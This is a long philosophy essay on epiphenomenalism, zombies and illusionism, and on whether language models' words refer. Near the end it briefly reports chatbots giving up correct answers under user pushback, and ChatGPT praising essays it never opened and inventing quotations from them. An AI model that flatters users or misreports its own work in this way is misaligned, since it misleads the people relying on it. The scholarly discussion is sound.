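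Chalmers suggests that quantum mechanics might give consciousness a causal role. In the standard formulation, a particle can be in a combination of states, such as being in two places, until a measurement leaves it in one of them. Physicists have no agreed definition of a measurement, so an interactionist could propose that a measurement is a conscious observation. But other interpretations give consciousness no special role. Chalmers also sees some force in the worry that consciousness could make an interesting difference to behaviour only by acting non-randomly, which would violate the probabilities that quantum mechanics predicts. He concludes that physics leaves room for interactionism, but admits there is little direct evidence that behaviour has non-physical causes.

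Russellian monists keep causal closure and still give experience a causal role. Russell observed that physics describes things by what they do. Mass, for example, is a tendency to resist acceleration, and physics leaves open what underlies this tendency. Russellian monists suggest that it may be felt quality, or some simpler ingredient of it. Experience would then underlie every physical cause rather than being an additional cause. Some add that a being without these inner qualities would share only a person's structure, so it would not be a true physical duplicate. The view's main difficulty is explaining how the inner natures of countless particles could combine into one person's experience of a tomato.

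Anyone who believes in zombies can therefore still accept interactionism, epiphenomenalism or some forms of Russellian monism. *Zapping the Zombies* notes, however, that an epiphenomenalist must accept that zombies are at least conceivable, because if felt quality has no physical effects, a world without it could look exactly like ours.

### Jackson's defence: a film, a fur coat and two newspapers

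Jackson defended a limited form of epiphenomenalism in 1982. He claimed only that certain properties of mental states, such as the hurtfulness of a pain, make no difference to the physical world. On his view, a pain could still make someone flinch through its other properties. He also left open whether felt qualities affect other mental states, and thought they might have to for people to become aware of them.

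The most natural objection is that the hurtfulness of pain obviously makes people avoid it. Jackson replied that one thing can regularly follow another without being its effect. In a Western, Lee Marvin's fist moves across the screen, and John Wayne's head then jerks in the same direction. The fist seems to move the head, but the projector and the film produce both images. An epiphenomenalist can say that a brain process likewise produces both the hurtfulness and the flinch.

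The comparison shows that the objection is not decisive, but it gives no reason to think that hurtfulness does nothing. We know that a projector produces the images in a film, and an editor could cut out the punch and leave the jerk of the head. Nobody has removed the hurtfulness of a pain and left the rest of the brain process unchanged. People with pain asymbolia say they feel pain but aren't bothered by it, but they aren't an example of this because their brains are damaged.

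Evolution suggests another objection. Felt qualities presumably evolved, and natural selection favours traits that help animals survive, which a trait with no effects cannot do. Jackson replied that a trait can also evolve as a by-product of a useful one. A polar bear's heavy coat slows it down, but the weight evolved because it comes with the thickness and warmth that help the bear survive. Felt quality might likewise be a by-product of useful brain processes.

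This is a good explanation of how an idle trait could exist, but a less satisfying one of why felt qualities suit their circumstances so well. Selection can explain why animals avoid burns, but if felt quality is inert, selection would have favoured the same avoidance even if burns had felt delightful. A thick coat has to be heavy, but according to the zombie argument, the same brain process could have occurred without any feeling. An epiphenomenalist must therefore appeal to extra laws of nature linking each kind of brain process to a feeling, and hope that those laws explain why harmful things generally hurt.

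Another objection is that if felt qualities don't affect behaviour, behaviour can't be evidence of them, and nobody could tell that other people have any. Jackson replied that one effect of a cause can be evidence of another effect of the same cause. Someone who reads in *The Times* that the football club Spurs won has excellent reason to think that *The Daily Telegraph* reported it too, though neither paper copies the other. The reader reasons back from one report to the match, and forward from the match to the other report. In the same way, an epiphenomenalist can reason back from a groan to a brain state, and forward from that state to a feeling of pain.

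Jackson conceded that the reasoning about pain is more doubtful than the reasoning about newspapers, because a reader can buy both papers and compare them, while a person can check the link between brain states and feelings only in their own case. He thought this was a problem for everyone who believes that other people have minds, and no worse for epiphenomenalists than for interactionists.

Critics could still complain that inert qualities explain nothing and that nobody understands how they fit into nature. Jackson agreed with the second point but thought we should expect this, because evolution equips animals to understand only what they need to survive. He imagined intelligent sea slugs whose sciences work well for the ocean floor where they live. The tough-minded slugs wrongly believe that these sciences could describe everything, and we may be in the same position. However, this reply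 would excuse belief in almost any undetectable property, so Jackson needed the knowledge argument to give a reason for believing in inert felt qualities in particular.

### If felt quality is inert, why does anyone mention it?

If hurtfulness causes no physical events, it plays no part in causing people to say "my tooth hurts", and it played no part in causing Jackson to write an article about hurtfulness. Lewis's objection about what Mary says on her release therefore applies to everything people say about their experiences.

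Chalmers calls this problem the *paradox of phenomenal judgment*. It arises from four claims, each of which he finds plausible:

1. Every physical event has a sufficient physical cause.
2. A physical account of the brain can explain people's judgments about their own consciousness.
3. The physical facts do not logically imply that anyone is conscious.
4. People know that they are conscious.

A judgment in this sense is whatever state leads a person to say that they are conscious and to reason accordingly, so a zombie has judgments too. If the first two claims are true, the judgment has a complete physical explanation. If the third is also true, that explanation does not refer to consciousness or imply it. People would then judge that they were conscious whether or not they were, and it is hard to see how such a judgment could be knowledge.

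Chalmers illustrates this with his own zombie twin, in a passage that Yudkowsky quotes. The twin spends long hours at a computer writing about the mysteries of consciousness. He says he loves deep greens and purples, and tells zombie materialists that they cannot do justice to experience. Nearly everything he says about consciousness is false, yet physical events explain why he says it. The same events happen in Chalmers's brain, so they also explain why Chalmers says it.

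The problem is less serious for judgments about the outside world. A person can judge that a tomato is red because their eyes and brain have registered the light, and it isn't too surprising if the felt quality of red plays no part. But someone who says "I am having a red sensation" seems to be reporting the sensation itself. When people correctly say there is water in a jug, the water is normally part of the reason they say so, and we would expect the same of sensations.

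Giving experience physical effects may not fully solve the problem. Suppose a non-physical state makes Chalmers type the word "consciousness". Chalmers argues that we could describe everything this state does without mentioning that it feels like anything, and the description would still explain the typing. He thinks the same is true if experience is the inner nature of matter. An interactionist can reply that something left out of a description can still have an effect. A doctor can describe what a poison does to the body without saying which chemical it is, but that chemical still causes the harm.

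### Chalmers's reply: beliefs that contain experiences

Many philosophers hold that a person can know about something only if it helped cause their belief about it. Chalmers replies that epiphenomenalists can reject this rule for experience, because an experience can be part of a belief about that experience.

Chalmers (2003), in *The Content and Epistemology of Phenomenal Belief*, distinguishes several ways Mary can think about the experience of red after her release. She can think of it as the experience that red things usually cause in people, or as "this quality", meaning the one she is attending to. She can also think of it directly as having the particular character it has, which Chalmers calls using a *pure phenomenal concept*. These ways of thinking must differ, because Mary learns something new when she finds out that red things usually cause experiences with that particular character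 in people.

Chalmers holds that the experience of red is part of this last concept, roughly as a patch of paint is part of the chart that displays its shade. If a belief about red experience includes the experience in a similar way, no causal link is needed to connect the two, and having the experience can justify the belief. A zombie would say the same words but, whatever they mean, would not have the same belief, so his mistake would give a conscious person no reason to doubt their own.

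Chalmers accepts that an onlooker could not tell a conscious person from a zombie. His reply explains how conscious people could know about their experiences, but not why they talk about them. The zombie's lips move in the same way for the same physical reasons, so the conscious person's special belief does not explain the movement.

If epiphenomenalism is true, the match between people's experiences and what they say about them is what Chalmers calls something of a lucky coincidence. If the laws that link brain processes to experiences are independent of physical laws, they could have been very different while people went on saying exactly the same things. Someone might have screamed that they were in agony while feeling mild amusement. An epiphenomenalist could try to show that the actual laws are the most natural ones, but Chalmers admits that this would be hard to show. Koksvik gives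 two other reasons why anyone who believes that experience is non-physical should prefer interactionism. Epiphenomenalism conflicts with deep-seated intuitions about what motivates people. Koksvik also argues that it makes the justification of people's judgments about their experiences independent of the experiences themselves, which Chalmers's reply was meant to avoid.

### Yudkowsky's black boxes

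Yudkowsky thinks zombies seem plausible because people picture consciousness as a passive listener who hears their thoughts without producing any. If the listener vanished, the thoughts would apparently continue unheard. But people can notice their own awareness and say aloud, "I am aware that I am aware," and then the listener seems to have affected their speech.

Yudkowsky argues that if consciousness had no effects, people would not talk about it all the time. He imagines aliens who give someone two boxes. The person can see the first box and feel its weight, but concludes that it has no effects because it doesn't respond to poking or questions. Without any effects, the person could not have thanked the aliens for it. The second box, left in the living room, truly has no effects, and the person has no idea that it is there. Yudkowsky thinks inert consciousness ought to be like the second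 box.

Yudkowsky presses the objection by dividing Chalmers into an "inner" Chalmers, who has experiences and justified beliefs about them, and an "outer" Chalmers, made up of physical processes alone, who types the books. Because the outer Chalmers would type the same words in a zombie world, he says, it has no valid reason for what it writes and is right only by a miracle. He compares it to part of a computer program that writes a conclusion into memory whether or not the conclusion is true. An AI able to inspect and repair itself would treat that part as a bug.

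Yudkowsky also counts what each theory has to assume. Interactionists propose a mysterious extra ingredient that makes people talk about it. Physicalists propose a physical process that nobody yet understands, which both is consciousness and makes people talk about it. Epiphenomenalists need an extra ingredient, a separate physical explanation of the talk, and a coincidence that makes the talk true. Yudkowsky favours physicalism, but he thinks even interactionism is simpler than epiphenomenalism.

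Yudkowsky's criticism is strong against epiphenomenalism but only partly fair to Chalmers. Chalmers's reply about beliefs that contain experiences was meant to explain how a conscious person's beliefs are justified, and the zombie twin's false statements do not refute it. Yudkowsky also treats epiphenomenalism as the natural result of believing in zombies and as Chalmers's settled position, but Chalmers calls it coherent but inelegant and counterintuitive, and takes interactionism and Russellian monism seriously as alternatives. The coincidence still remains, and Chalmers concedes that it is a real drawback of epiphenomenalism.

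### Illusionism: explaining the talk and stopping there

If a physical account can explain why people believe in felt qualities, perhaps nothing more needs explaining. *Illusionists* hold that experience only seems to have special qualities beyond what physical science could describe. They accept that people notice injuries, dislike them and complain about them, but deny that any further quality lies behind these responses. On their view, the question of whether such a quality does anything does not arise.

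Chalmers regards this as the most powerful argument on the physicalist side. He compares it to the argument that if psychology and history fully explained why people believe in gods, the belief would no longer be evidence that gods exist. But he thinks the comparison fails because people proposed gods to explain other things, such as the order in nature, whereas they simply find themselves in pain, and the pain needs an explanation whether or not it explains anything else. An illusionist will answer that people's conviction that they are directly aware of a felt quality is one more belief for brain science to explain. Neither side can easily persuade the other, because they disagree about what the evidence is.

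Illusionists need to explain why creatures without special qualities would claim to have them. Scott Alexander tries to do this in *P-Zombies Would Report Qualia*. He imagines beings who have no experience but can do everything people can. Without assuming that they talk about experience, he considers what they would say if someone showed them a rose and asked how they knew it was red.

- They would not describe light-sensitive cells and nerves, because they might know no biology.
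- They would not say that their mouths had simply moved, because they can tell deliberate speech from a spasm.
- They would say that they had received some visual information about the rose. This could not be a short description in words, because they could draw the petals and the bend of the stem in detail.
- They would not report the colours as lists of numbers. Nobody can read a page of colour codes at a glance, but these beings recognise the rose at once.

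Alexander concludes that they would report a detailed picture in which each point simply struck them as having the right colour. Such a report sounds very much like a person's description of the redness of red.

His argument makes it more believable that physical processes alone could produce such reports, but he doesn't explain why anyone would insist that the redness could not be physical. Alexander thinks his conclusion helps epiphenomenalists, because it shows that people could talk about experience without experience causing them to, though epiphenomenalists still have to explain the coincidence. It may help illusionists more, since they have no coincidence to explain. But he remains puzzled, because it still seems obvious to him that he has experiences.

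### Why Jackson changed his mind

Jackson came to think that the problem of talk and knowledge was fatal to his earlier view. In *Postscript on Qualia* (1998), he begins from the fact that people know what red looks like even when they are not seeing it. Seeing red leaves a memory trace that sustains this knowledge. He adds that a false memory trace would sustain it equally well, so a person could in principle know what red looks like without ever having seen it.

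He then proposes, as a rough rule, that people should not hold opinions that go beyond what is required by the best theory of how they acquired them. When Mary leaves her room, purely physical events turn her from someone who doesn't know what red looks like into someone who does. By this rule, she has no good reason to think she has learned about anything non-physical.

Jackson no longer thought the newspaper analogy helped defend inert qualities. He still accepted that one newspaper's report can be evidence of another report that it did not cause. But readers know that newspapers report the same matches only because newspapers have affected those readers. Nobody could have learned in this way that brain states are accompanied by inert qualities, because such qualities have never affected any person or brain.

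Jackson still had to explain why Mary seems to learn something non-physical. He argues that experience supplies complicated information unusually easily. A visitor who wants to know whether the weather in Chicago is typical for the time of year has to gather facts from several sources. Jackson thinks that seeing red also conveys information about complicated relations, including what is going on inside the viewer, but does so at a glance. People usually learn only simple facts, such as an object's being round, that easily. They therefore mistake what they learn for a simple quality, and since they can't find that quality in any physical description, they conclude that it isn't physical.

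Jackson's *Mind and Illusion* develops this into an account of redness. To experience red is to be in a state that represents something as red, and the state need not have any special redness of its own. Similarly, a belief that there is a ghost in the attic is about a ghost even if there are no ghosts. If Mary looked for the redness of her experience, she would be making a similar mistake to someone who looked for the ghost inside the belief. Jackson had become a physicalist, and he now held that Mary could in principle deduce what red looks like from the physical facts. Loar agreed that the physical facts settle what red looks like, but thought that nobody could work it out from them by reasoning.

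William Robinson, an epiphenomenalist, argues in *Jackson's apostasy* (2002) that Jackson's direct argument assumes what it needs to prove, and that Jackson fails to explain away the intuition about Mary. Jackson's rule is a sensible test of a rumour, which reaches people only through a chain of causes. But if Chalmers is right that an experience can be part of a belief, the causes of that belief are not the only evidence for it. Jackson's argument is therefore strongest against people who agree with him that all knowledge of experience comes through its effects.

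### Why a blind person is not a zombie

A zombie has all the functions of its human double, but a person born blind lacks those that sight provides, and a text-only model has no eyes or brain. Epiphenomenalists predict identical behavior only for physically identical beings, so they can expect a blind person or a text-only model to behave differently from a sighted person for ordinary physical reasons.

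Suppose sighted people were better than blind people at some kind of reasoning about colour, even when both knew the same facts. An epiphenomenalist could say that seeing colours had changed sighted people's brains, for instance by giving them a picture-like way of storing colours, and that this change explained their advantage. On this view, the felt quality of red would have accompanied the change without contributing to it. Equal performance would not support epiphenomenalism, since the two groups might have reached the same answers in different ways.

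For the same reason, an epiphenomenalist has no grounds for telling people they could do without experience. Miss C, the student who was born unable to feel pain, burned herself on a radiator because her body lacked a warning system. If hurtfulness has no effects, the brain processes that produce it in other people would have protected her, but the hurtfulness itself would not. In humans the two occur together, so anyone who wanted the protection would have to accept the pain.

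Comparing how well different beings perform therefore cannot settle whether felt quality is inert. Evidence about the causes of behaviour could be more informative. If neuroscientists found brain events that had no sufficient physical cause and regularly followed certain experiences, causal closure would be in doubt and the case for interactionism would be much stronger. If they traced every step from the eye to the words "that looks red" and found no gap, that would be strong evidence against interactionism. But it would not decide between physicalism, Russellian monism and epiphenomenalism, because supporters of all three expect that result.

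## Can a word refer to something its user has never experienced?

Experience could matter to language even if it didn't affect anyone's behaviour. Whether it does depends on what establishes *reference*, the relation between a word and the thing in the world it is about.

People can usually refer to things they have never experienced. They talk about Aristotle, who died more than two thousand years ago, and about quarks, which nobody has seen. Russell's explanation was that people know such things by description, so the word refers to whatever fits the description. John Searle later proposed that each name is associated with a set of descriptions, and that different speakers may know different ones. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* gives the example of someone whose only knowledge of Aristotle, learned from a syllabus, is that he wrote the *Nicomachean Ethics*.

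### How a chain of use secures reference

In *Naming and Necessity* (1980), the philosopher Saul Kripke argued that what a name refers to doesn't depend on how the speaker would describe its bearer. Some people's only belief about Einstein is that he invented the atomic bomb. They are wrong, but they are still talking about him. Other people know only that Cicero was a Roman orator, which is true of many men, but they still refer to Cicero when they use his name.

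Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, describe a logic student called Luke who has never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. Luke reads a one-sentence article that falsely says Peano proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete, and he texts the news to a friend. Kurt Gödel actually proved this. Luke's message is false, so it must be about Peano. If "Peano" in the message referred to whoever fitted Luke's belief, it would refer to Gödel, and the message would be true.

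Kripke explains reference by a name's history. Somebody first attaches the name to a thing, in what Kripke calls a baptism. Other people learn the name from the first users and pass it on. In Luke's case, the chain might run from Peano's parents to his colleagues, then to historians, the writer of the article and finally Luke. Luke's word refers to Peano because the chain leads back to Peano, whether or not Luke knows about it.

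Even the person who introduces a name need not have met its bearer, because they can use a description to specify whom they are naming. Cappelen and Dever, in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), imagine giving the name "Alfred" to the first person to buy a copy of their book. Physicists similarly introduced "quark" for whatever particles would explain certain patterns among the particles they could detect. Most people who use the word today could not give that description, but they learned the word through a chain of speakers that leads back to people who could.

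### What surroundings and experts contribute

In his best-known thought experiment, from 1975, Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the clear liquid in its rivers is XYZ, a different chemical from H₂O. An Earth speaker and her double on Twin Earth, living before anyone knew the chemistry, both believe that water is clear, drinkable and falls as rain, and what they call water tastes the same to both. But the Earth speaker's word "water" refers to H₂O and her double's refers to XYZ, because those are the liquids their communities have been using the word for.

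Each speaker has experience of her own liquid. The example shows that experience is not enough to fix reference, since two people whose experiences match can refer to different things.

Experts can also fix what a word refers to. Putnam supposed that most English speakers can't tell an elm from a beech, and may believe the same things about both. If such a speaker points at an elm and says "This is a beech", the statement is still false. Their word refers to beeches because they use it to mean whatever trees experts call beeches.

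Tyler Burge extended the point from words to thoughts in *Individualism and the Mental* (1979). A patient tells his doctor that his arthritis has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that arthritis affects only joints, and the patient accepts the correction instead of replying that he was using the word in his own sense. He therefore seems to have had a false belief about arthritis all along. Burge then imagines the same man, with the same sensations and medical history, in a community that also uses "arthritis" for pains in the thigh. There his belief would have been true, because it would have been about a different condition.

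Kripke thought that a person who learns a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person they learned it from. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark, for example, has not continued the old chain. *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* (Koch 2025) argues that this intention is needed only when someone first learns a name. On this view, people later use the name automatically, without intending anything about reference, and it keeps its reference unless they decide to change it.

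None of this requires acquaintance with the thing. But Luke has met other people, and Burge's patient has felt other pains. Their cases show that a speaker can refer to a particular thing without having experienced it, but not that someone with no experience of the world could refer to anything.

### Symbols that lead only to other symbols

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad argued in 1990 that some of the symbols in a system must be connected to the world. He asked readers to imagine learning Chinese as a first language from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only in Chinese. Every definition leads to more symbols, so the learner never finds out what any of them stands for. Harnad called this the *symbol grounding problem*. He proposed connecting some basic symbols to an ability to recognise things through the senses, and building the rest out of those. Someone who can recognise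 horses and stripes can learn that a zebra is a striped horse, and can then recognise the first zebra they see.

Harnad's argument is convincing when applied to a whole language. If a sealed-off community had only symbols defined by one another, nothing would make its word "water" stand for H₂O instead of XYZ, or for a liquid at all. Mathematical and logical words may be exceptions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the view, defended by Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill, that the meaning of a concept such as "prime number" lies largely in its relations to other concepts. But relations among words can't explain why the name "Peano" refers to the mathematician Peano.

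Not every speaker may need first-hand contact with what a word refers to. If speakers pass a word's reference on to one another, a community could share the contact that some of its members have. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) applies this idea to AI and concludes that language models get around Harnad's symbol grounding problem without solving it, because they rely on connections to the world that people have already made.

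Contact with the world also differs from experience of it. A robot that used a camera to tell zebras from horses would have the kind of ability Harnad described, whether or not it felt anything. His argument therefore supports a need for causal contact, but not for acquaintance.

### Does "that" require conscious attention?

The philosopher John Campbell does make an argument about consciousness in *Reference and Consciousness* (2002). He imagines a listener at a crowded party whose companion keeps making remarks about "that woman". The listener sees many faces but hasn't picked out hers. Suppose that, like a blindsight patient, he could point to the right woman if made to guess. Campbell holds that he still wouldn't know whom his companion meant. He would know only once he had picked her out and attended to her consciously.

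Campbell's party example is persuasive about what the listener knows, but the listener lacks information as well as an experience. Until he picks out the woman's face, he can't say what she is wearing or notice when she leaves. A system that tracked the woman and could answer questions about her might know whom "that woman" meant without any felt experience. Campbell would deny this, but the example doesn't settle the question, because paying attention to the woman improves both the listener's information and his experience.

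Using a word that refers to something also differs from knowing what it refers to. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, describe a doctor who points at Room 9 and says "She should receive her medication", thinking of his patient Mary. He doesn't know that Mary has swapped rooms with Jane. A nurse who gives the medication to Jane can fairly say that she followed his instructions. If so, the doctor's "she" referred to Jane, though he wasn't looking at her or thinking of her. Campbell could accept this and add that the doctor didn't know who his word referred to.

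If Campbell is right, conscious attention may be essential at the start of many of the chains through which people pass on names, such as when somebody looks at a baby and says "Let's call him Giuseppe". People who learn the name later need not have attended to the baby. So even on Campbell's view, a community in which some people are conscious of things could pass on names to a member who is not. "This" and "that" are different because they have no fixed referent to inherit, so each use needs something to pick out its object.

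### A thinker with no senses, and one that can also talk

Chalmers explores what a speaker with no sensory contact could refer to by imagining a *pure thinker*, a being that can think but has never been able to sense anything or form mental images. The eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna described a similar case, the floating man, who comes into existence suspended in the air with his eyes covered and his limbs apart, and knows that he exists although he perceives nothing. Chalmers finds no contradiction in the idea of a pure thinker and no good reason to think one impossible, though he doubts that a human born without senses would ever develop thought.

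Chalmers then adds language. A *pure thinker/talker* takes in and produces words directly, without hearing or seeing them. The comparison shows what words alone could add:

| Thought | Pure thinker | Pure thinker/talker |
|---|---|---|
| Two plus two is four | Yes | Yes |
| Something causes my thoughts | Yes | Yes |
| Obama is from Hawaii | Only about "the person with such-and-such characteristics" | Yes, by using the name |
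| That person is hungry | No | Only if someone else has already picked the person out |

A pure thinker can describe someone who is in fact Obama, but it arguably can't think of him as people ordinarily do, because nothing connects it to him. A pure thinker/talker that receives sentences about Obama is connected to him, because he helped cause people to write them.

Chalmers also gives a Twin Earth version. Two physically identical pure thinker/talkers, one on each planet, receive and produce the same sentences about "water". Neither has ever touched a liquid, but the one on Earth refers to H₂O and the one on Twin Earth refers to XYZ. This difference comes entirely from the communities that supply their words.

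Chalmers accepts that neither being could look at an object and think of it as "that". But a pure thinker/talker could use "that" to refer to the words it receives, or it could borrow the reference from someone else's "that". If a person says "That person is hungry", it can answer "OK, that person is hungry" and refer to the same person. Chalmers also accepts that its grasp of words such as "red" and "painful" is limited.

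### From Luke to language models

Mandelkern and Linzen apply the same reasoning to actual models. They compare Luke's text message with a trail in the sand that ants happen to leave in the shape of the same sentence. Only Luke has said something about Peano. His message differs from the trail in its history, and a model trained on the article Luke read would share that history. Critics might instead attribute the difference to Luke's beliefs and experiences, which would make a text-only model like the ants, but Luke has no experience of Peano and almost no true beliefs about him. The critics say that a model receives only the forms of words, and that forms alone can't determine what words refer to. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that people have already used the forms in its training text to refer.

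They also describe Izzy, a person isolated from birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that responds to his brainwaves and lets him exchange text messages with people outside. He gradually learns to write messages such as "Get me out of here!" and sentences about Peano. They expect most readers to accept that Izzy refers to Peano. Izzy lacks the ordinary experience that Luke had, but he is human, so readers probably also assume that he is conscious and means what he writes. They may accept that he refers to Peano because of those assumptions, which they would not automatically make about a model.

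Mandelkern and Linzen claim that a lack of experience does not prevent models' words from referring. The important question, in their view, is whether the chain of use that connects a word to its referent reaches models in the right way. They do not claim to have proved that models' words refer.

### Is history enough to pick out one thing?

Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, objects that a word's history can't settle what it refers to, even when people use it. History can explain why "water" on Earth refers to H₂O and not XYZ, because there was no XYZ here. But every sample of H₂O that people have called "water" also contained oxygen, so something other than history must explain why the word refers to H₂O and not to oxygen.

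Deferring to chemists seems to help, since they don't use "water" for pure oxygen. But Ostertag points out that chemists also use the word for impure drinking water when they ask for a glass of it, and that what they count as water varies from one experiment to another. Ordinary speakers would have to defer to just the right uses, and it is hard to explain how they do so without appealing to their beliefs or abilities.

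The objection refutes the idea that a word's history alone settles what it refers to, but it doesn't show that each user must supply whatever else is needed. The people who established the word "water" were interested in a liquid they could drink and wash in. If their interests settled what the word referred to, later speakers could inherit that reference, as Luke did with "Peano". Ostertag himself allows that models' words could refer if models can intend to use words as others do, or if such intentions are unnecessary.

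### What if a model intends nothing?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that intentions are necessary for meaning. In one example, Sita sees a cricket bat caught in a window, mistakes it for the animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Most people would call her statement false, although it would be true if "bat" meant the sporting equipment. Her intention seems to have determined which kind of bat she was talking about. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think training gives a model, at most, the aim of predicting the next piece of text, so when it writes "bat", the word refers to neither kind.

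Stone and Stojnić reply by pointing to slips of the tongue. A speaker who means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but says "rats" by mistake, has said something false about rats. The speaker never intended to use that word, so an intention can't have made it refer to rats. They hold that reference depends on which word the speaker's language system selected and where that word came from. Their account also covers Sita, because she selected the word for the animal.

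Whether a model selects words in this sense is partly an empirical question. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that a model encodes "bat" the same way whichever kind of bat is meant. That is true only of the initial vector, which the model then adjusts to fit the surrounding words. Mandelkern and Linzen cite research on BERT in which the adjusted vectors for an ambiguous word formed a separate cluster for each sense. A model's "bat" can therefore be the animal word in one sentence and the cricket word in another.

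Koch doubts that models have intentions, but thinks their design serves the same purpose. Kripke needed intentions because people are free to give an old name to something new, such as an aardvark. A model doesn't choose whether to continue a practice, since its makers built it to use words as they are used in its training text. Koch's argument is plausible for old names, but it doesn't cover new ones. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald asked GPT-4 to rename a historical figure. It described "Marion Starlight", recognisably Robespierre, who helped lead the French Revolution and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. Lederman and Mahowald took this as a sign that the model intended to refer to him. Stone and Stojnić reply that the same description would still be about Robespierre if a person wrote it while confusedly thinking of someone else. If a description can introduce a name, as with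 "Alfred", no further intention may be needed.

### Does a model belong to the community?

Luke can borrow the name "Peano" because he belongs to a community that uses it. Mandelkern and Linzen think models have some claim to belong too, because they converse in fairly ordinary ways and make many of the inferences that speakers make, such as that an elm is a tree. Green (2025) sets a weaker requirement in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*. He thinks a model's words carry their usual meaning because the model produces them in a way that is sensitive to grammar. Koch replies, in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, that producing words in this way requires an intention to use a language. Someone who accidentally makes the sound "go" while coughing has not used the word, even if they know the grammar.

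According to the philosopher David Lewis, taking part in a convention requires people to coordinate intentionally, which may exclude models. Stone and Stojnić don't think this matters, because a chess program doesn't intend to follow the rules of chess, but its outputs are still chess moves.

Burge's patient belonged to his community partly because he let the doctor correct him. Chatbots also accept correction, but not always from the right people. Stone and Stojnić report research showing that chatbots often abandon a correct answer when a user challenges it. A patient who dropped the word's ordinary meaning whenever anyone objected would not be deferring to medical usage. Giving in so easily does not cut a model's words off from their history, but it makes the model an unreliable member of the community. *Technohybridism* (2026) raises the opposite possibility, that models could change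 a community's usage once people read and reuse what they write. The models would then help determine what words mean, whether or not they counted as members.

### Parrots, printed pages and word counts

If a word's history determines whether it refers, a parrot that has learned to squawk "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" seems as able to refer to Peano as Luke is, and so does the page where Luke read the sentence. The words on the page do refer to Peano, but the page itself doesn't refer to anything or know who he was. Mandelkern and Linzen, Koch, and Stone and Stojnić all draw the same distinction for models, between whether a model's words refer and whether the model itself refers to anything.

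Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful, because the copier preserves what Carson wrote. But a language model composes sentences that nobody has written before, so there is no original whose meaning it could preserve. They also argue that the model isn't sensitive to meaning, because training would have produced exactly the same model if people had written the same sentences but meant something entirely different by them.

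This is also true of Chalmers's two pure thinker/talkers, which are identical inside but refer to different liquids. Anyone who accepts Twin Earth already thinks that reference can differ without any difference inside the speaker. The argument would work only if a speaker's own mind had to determine what its words refer to, which Putnam denied.

*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* objects that training uses text only as data. Someone who counts how often "and" appears in philosophy books also uses meaningful sentences as data, without continuing anyone's use of a name. On this view, a model's words still refer, because its designers built it to produce true answers, much as a thermostat's display can truthfully give the temperature without intending anything. The output of an identical model that came together by accident would mean nothing. But the comparison with counting leaves out that a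 trained model, unlike a word count, goes on to use "Peano" in new sentences about mathematics and Italy, because people used the name that way.

The parrot lacks this ability to recombine. It repeats one string of sounds and doesn't treat "Peano" as a name that could appear in another sentence. By Stone and Stojnić's standard, it probably hasn't selected a word, although the sounds have the right history.

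Models also use words such as "those" and "it", which get their reference from the conversation. Stone and Stojnić discuss a 2025 exchange in which the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose among her essays. ChatGPT offered to look at "those pieces", a phrase that got its reference from her message, as it would for Chalmers's pure thinker/talker. It then praised essays it had not opened and quoted lines she had never written. Stone and Stojnić argue that its claims could be false only if its words were about her essays. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would say that readers only pretend the words have meaning, as they might with the ants' trail. But ChatGPT wrote "those pieces" because Guinzburg had mentioned her essays, whereas the ants' trail has no connection with Peano.

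## Do words for experience mean the same from someone who never had it?

Two expressions can refer to the same thing and still differ in meaning. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus, but people once used both names without knowing they were talking about one planet. So even if belonging to the same community of speakers makes a blind person's word "red" refer to the same colour as a sighted person's, the two people may mean different things by it.

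How much this matters depends on what the speaker is talking about:

- "The tomato is red" is about a surface.
- "Red looks warmer than blue" is about how colours look to people.
- "I am in pain" is a report on the speaker.

How red looks to the speaker matters least in a sentence like "The tomato is red." Suppose a woman has seen red and green swapped since birth, so that ripe tomatoes look to her the way grass looks to other people. She learned the word "red" from tomatoes and fire engines, like everyone else, so she uses it correctly, and she is right when she says that a tomato is red.

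The swap matters when she looks at the tomato and says "I am having a red experience". Chalmers says her sentence is false, though she doesn't know it, if "red experience" means the kind that red things usually cause in her community, and true if it means the kind they usually cause in her. He adds that real people like her may exist, since Nida-Rümelin has argued from the biology of colour blindness that a small fraction of the population may see colours this way.

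"Red looks warmer than blue" can also mean two things. It may mean that people associate red with heat, which a blind person can know and say as well as anyone. Or the speaker may be comparing two looks they know from experience. Chalmers thinks no public word fully conveys such a look, because listeners can only identify it indirectly, for instance as whatever the speaker is experiencing now. He allows that words for similarity and difference between experiences may be an exception. If they are, a blind person may fully understand the claim that orange looks more like red than blue does, because they know from hearing and touch what it is for two experiences to be alike.

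Someone who has never felt pain, such as Miss C, can understand other people's reports of it as describing a state that makes them cry out and protect an injured limb. If she said "I am in pain", her sentence would be false, but it could still have its ordinary meaning.

### Wittgenstein's beetle in the box

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined a community in which everyone has a box and calls whatever is in it a "beetle". Nobody can look into anyone else's box, and each person claims to know what a beetle is only from looking at their own. Different people might have different things in their boxes, and some boxes might be empty. If the word "beetle" had a use in their language, it would not name the thing in the box, because the contents would make no difference to how people used the word.

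Wittgenstein accepted that people have pains, but he attacked the idea that "pain" gets its meaning by naming something only the person in pain can inspect. Children learn the word when they fall over and cry, and adults correct them if they misuse it. If this public use fixes the meaning, anyone who has mastered it means what everyone else means. On this view, a blind person who uses "red" competently means the same by it as a sighted person, even though they cannot apply the word by looking.

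The story makes it plausible that "beetle" has a shared meaning whatever is in the boxes. But someone with an empty box could use the word just as others do, and still be wrong if they said their box had something in it. Followers of Wittgenstein would object that this again treats pain as an object in a box. Their opponents would answer that there is surely a difference between being in pain and only behaving as if one were.

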